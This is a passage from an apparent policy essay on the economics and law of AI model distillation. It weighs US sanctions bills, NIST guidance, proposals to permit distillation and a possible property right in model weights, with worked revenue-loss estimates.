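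The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the bill on 22 April, a day before the White House issued its own memorandum on distillation (Just Security, *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*). The vote was 43 to 0 (The Lobby, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026). The Center for Data Innovation (2026) supports the bill's aim because it thinks existing laws on computer fraud and trade secrets probably can't stop large state-backed campaigns, but it wants narrower wording that doesn't discourage legitimate research. Hansen (2026) was still urging the government to pass the bill in mid-November, in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

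The second bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, is much milder. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write voluntary standards for preventing distillation by companies from Russia, China, Iran and North Korea. NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing that helps open-weight developers (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). Representatives Pat Harrigan, a Republican, and George Whitesides, a Democrat, announced the bill only in late October, so it has even less time to pass.

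Neither bill would create a property right.

| | Sanctions under H.R. 8283 | NIST guidance | Broad right in weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The US government | Developers that choose to follow it | The model's owner |
| Against whom | Foreign companies and individuals | Nobody, since it only advises on defence | Anyone the courts can reach |
| Effect on an American Cedar | None | Better defences may stop it | Alder can sue |
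| What Alder receives | No payment | Advice | Damages, a court order or licence fees |

Sanctions would raise Alder's revenue only if they deterred copying, and they would give Alder no new power over its American competitors. The government already has some of the necessary powers, and IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* recommends using both the Entity List and a 2022 law on intellectual property theft. But the use of sanctions also depends on diplomacy. Uren recounts that in June the US government planned to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on the Entity List but held back to avoid a dispute with Beijing. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that by mid-October it had still not listed any company over distillation. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, reports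 that China has threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models.

A private right would let Alder sue without waiting for the President to act. That could help Alder, but its lawsuit might disrupt the government's trade negotiations.

### The case for permitting distillation

Garry Tan, who runs the startup accelerator Y Combinator, would do nothing to stop distillation. In interviews quoted in Slashdot's *Should US Open-Weight AI Labs 'Distill' Frontier Models Too?* (2026), Tan argues that smaller American developers should be free to distil frontier models openly, as paying customers. He thinks AI companies go too far in dictating what customers do with the answers they buy, especially since those companies trained their own models on other people's work without asking. He most fears a future in which "there's just one company". He accepts that frontier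 models must keep a price premium large enough to pay for their development, and calls the balance "a tightrope".

The argument about fairness is not evidence of how permitting distillation would affect investment. Tan's worry about concentration is more relevant, because distillation is one of the few ways a company with little money can offer something close to a frontier model. But distillation can also make it harder for Alder to keep charging a premium. Alder could still charge much more than the seller of a distilled model that arrives a year late and performs somewhat worse, but it may not be able to if the distilled model arrives within weeks.

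Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, also favours permitting distillation. According to the summary in Huxiu's Chinese translation of his article, he wants Congress to make the collection of training data fair use by law and lift the restrictions on distilling frontier models. Chinese open-weight developers can cut their costs by distilling American models, while their American competitors have to respect the terms of service. Lifting the restrictions would remove that disadvantage. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) starts from the same concern, that Chinese developers have become the default suppliers of open weights, and proposes a legal safe harbour for open-weight models.

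Developers now forbid distillation by contract, so leaving copyright law alone would not be enough to permit it. Congress would also have to make those terms unenforceable, at least in part. Developers could respond by raising prices, hiding more of a model's reasoning or selling access only to customers they trust, which could leave ordinary users worse off.

Guan has proposed a compromise in which developers get exclusivity for a limited time and then must license their models. Suppose Alder could forbid distillation of each new model for six months and then had to license it for a reasonable fee. If the model's monthly revenue halved every six months, Alder would earn half of the model's lifetime revenue before any licensed imitation appeared. Cedar would get a lawful way to learn from slightly older models. But a regulator or court would have to set the fee, since Alder could otherwise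 defeat the scheme by asking too much. The scheme would also give Alder another reason to release new models often, because each would start a new exclusive period. And a foreign developer that ignored American law could distil the model on the day of its release, while Cedar would have to wait six months.

### How much copying takes from the leader

Copying reduces a leader's profit if it lets followers arrive sooner or charge less. Harrigan puts the American lead over other countries at 6 to 12 months, and says that followers can keep up by distilling at 5 to 10 percent of the cost. These are a politician's estimates in support of his own bill. They also combine everything that keeps followers close, including published research, staff who change jobs and the followers' own discoveries. Anthropic attributes the Chinese developers' rapid progress "in significant part" to distillation but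 doesn't estimate how much.

Kimi K3 shows why distillation can't fully explain a model's performance. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and by the weekend of 18 July people were arguing about K3, which Thompson describes as approaching the state of the art. For part of those six weeks, US export controls effectively prevented anyone from using Fable. Training a large model usually takes months, so Moonshot had probably done most of the work on K3 before it could have collected any answers from Fable. It could still have used Fable in the final stages of training, or earlier versions of Claude before that. Distillers can move fast. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

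The table below estimates the revenue a leader loses to distillation, as a percentage of the model's lifetime revenue. In its invented scenarios, monthly revenue from the model is highest at launch and then halves every three, six or 12 months. With distillation, followers catch up six months after launch. Without it, they would catch up later, and the leader would keep the customers it now loses in the meantime.

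| How much later followers would arrive without distillation | Share of customers they take in that time | Revenue halves every 3 months | Every 6 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 30% | 4% | 4% | 3% |
| 6 months | 30% | 6% | 8% | 6% |
| 12 months | 50% | 12% | 19% | 18% |

The leader loses less than a tenth of a model's lifetime revenue to distillation unless distillation saves followers a whole year and they take half of the market. How fast models lose value makes less difference than one might expect. When revenue falls quickly, the leader earns most of it before followers arrive, and when it falls slowly, much of it comes after they would have caught up without distillation.

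Lower prices could hurt the leader more than lost customers do. Thompson gives the example of a developer that spends 50 cents running its model for every dollar of sales. If competition forced it to cut its price by 10 percent, its gross profit would fall by 20 percent. For now, he expects the leading developers to be fine. K3 costs about half as much per output token as Sol, but it reportedly uses many more tokens per answer, which can cancel out the difference. Huxiu's summary adds that a shortage of computing power is keeping the leaders' prices up. A developer that can already sell all its computing power loses little when one customer leaves.

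In the worked example of a race between two firms, a ban on distillation that recovered 4 percent of lifetime revenue would raise V, the value of winning, from 60 to about 63. If the loser gave up the same amount, L, the value of losing, would fall from 40 to 37. The ban would then speed up the race unless it made research about 15 percent more expensive. That threshold rises to about 26 percent for the 8 percent revenue loss and about 74 percent for the 19 percent loss. The leaders already forbid distillation in their terms of use, so a ban might raise their research costs by less than any of these thresholds. They would then have some reason to hurry, provided they could get more chips and staff and the ban stopped the companies that were actually copying.

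### Investment without a right, and progress outside the weights

Technology companies are already investing heavily without an exclusive right in model weights. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count cited in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). The total covers data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, along with some unrelated items.

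This is strong evidence against the claim that companies won't invest in AI unless the law protects their models, but weaker evidence that a property right would change nothing. Much of the money pays for buildings and chips, which nobody can copy the way they can copy a model. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle also rent computing power to other companies, so they can earn money even when a customer runs an open-weight or distilled model. A developer that sells only access to its own model has more to lose from copying, and its investors might put in more money if it had a property right. But such developers have financed frontier models without one, so any extra investment would add to a race that is already fast.

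A right in weights would also not cover much of what produces the next model, because algorithms and computing power are not part of a weights file. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms have contributed most to the growth of models' abilities in recent years, though he calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

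Better algorithms also let followers catch up without distilling anyone's model. Suppose the computing needed to reach a given ability falls to a sixth of its previous level each year. Matching a model that cost $100 million to train would then cost about $17 million a year later and less than $3 million after two years. Either a narrow or a broad right would allow a rival to train its own model this way, so the value of Alder's exclusivity would fall quickly, whatever term the legislature chose.

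Kaplan's account also suggests that a right would be hard to design. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ calculations in training, and outsiders have typically overestimated the number. If a legislature set a minimum training cost to limit the right to frontier models, it could exclude some of them by mistake. Including the cost of the research and failed experiments behind a model might work better, but developers could inflate those costs far more easily than the cost of one training run.

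A broad right would protect somewhat more than the weights, because a model's answers can pass on skills that came from better training methods. Cedar might use Alder's answers to teach its model to solve difficult programming problems without knowing how Alder had taught its own, and would have to copy again when Alder released its next model. Blocking distillation would therefore slow a follower like Cedar more than it would slow a rival with its own research.

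### Who could use a broad right

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had the strongest public models in late 2026. Several Chinese developers were close behind, including Moonshot and Alibaba, whose K3 and Qwen3.8 Max models caused alarm in the United States in July. All three American companies have accused Chinese developers of distillation. The three are also best able to enforce a broad right, because they can search their own services' records for suspicious use and afford long lawsuits.

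Anyone can run an open-weight model on their own computers and train another model on its answers, and the developer will have no record of the questions. The developer could therefore own a broad property right and still be almost unable to use it against distillation. It would have a better chance against companies that sold fine-tuned versions of its model, but many open-weight developers want people to make those.

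Smaller developers would face claims from all three leaders. A startup that trained a good programming model on public data could spend more on proving that none of the data came from Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini than on training the model. The leaders could license their models to each other, as large chip companies did with patents, but a startup would have to pay for a licence. The leaders might also refuse to grant licences, since their current terms ban using their models to build competing ones.

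The right could also apply to people who never distilled anything. If K3 contains abilities that Moonshot took from Claude, an American company that downloads K3 and fine-tunes it for hospitals might be infringing Anthropic's right. That company is much easier to sue than Moonshot. Developers adapt popular Chinese models so widely that a successful claim over one model could threaten thousands of businesses. Many would switch to a closed American model, which would increase the market power of the same three companies. A legislature could prevent this by protecting anyone who downloaded a model in good faith. But many people would then use that protection to keep running distilled models, and the right would lose much of its value to Alder.

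These effects on concentration seem more likely than any large effect on speed. They could occur even if distillation takes little revenue from the leaders, as long as smaller companies fear being sued.

### Whether it would bind foreign rivals

An American property right would ordinarily apply only to what people do in the United States. A developer that trained a distilled model in China might infringe only when it offered the model to American customers. An American court could probably make Alibaba pay damages, because the company has operations in the United States and a listing on the New York Stock Exchange, but a company with no American assets could ignore the judgment.

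American developers could try suing in China under the unfair competition rule that protected Douyin's cartoon filter. But Douyin showed that it had lost users to the copy, and Anthropic would struggle to show the same because it does not offer Claude commercially in China.

Uren doubts that even the government can do much. He describes a large and profitable grey market in China for access to American models. Most of the customers are ordinary users such as students and programmers, and the sellers also sell records of their conversations to developers as a by-product. A developer that buys those records may never have opened an account with Alder. Unlike a contract, a broad right would in principle cover such a developer, but Alder would still have to find it and sue it in a court with jurisdiction over it.

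An American right would therefore restrict American followers more effectively than Chinese ones. Every company in the table of allegations is Chinese. If the right stopped little of their copying, it would barely increase the leaders' revenue or their incentive to hurry. American open-weight developers would also fall further behind their Chinese competitors.

Supporters of action against distillation hope it will give the United States more time. Hansen argues that keeping American technology from foreign companies would let the country develop its models more safely, and Whitesides makes the same case for the NIST bill. A longer lead over China would help only if American developers used it to slow down. Three of them are so close together that none can slow down alone without falling behind the other two.

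An effective ban could also make China compete harder. Harrigan believes that Chinese developers deliberately stay six to 12 months behind because following is cheap, and plan to overtake the United States later. In the race formula, cheap following means a high value of L, which weakens the incentive to be first. If a ban made following expensive, Chinese developers would have more reason to pay for their own frontier research, and according to Harrigan they have saved the money to do it.
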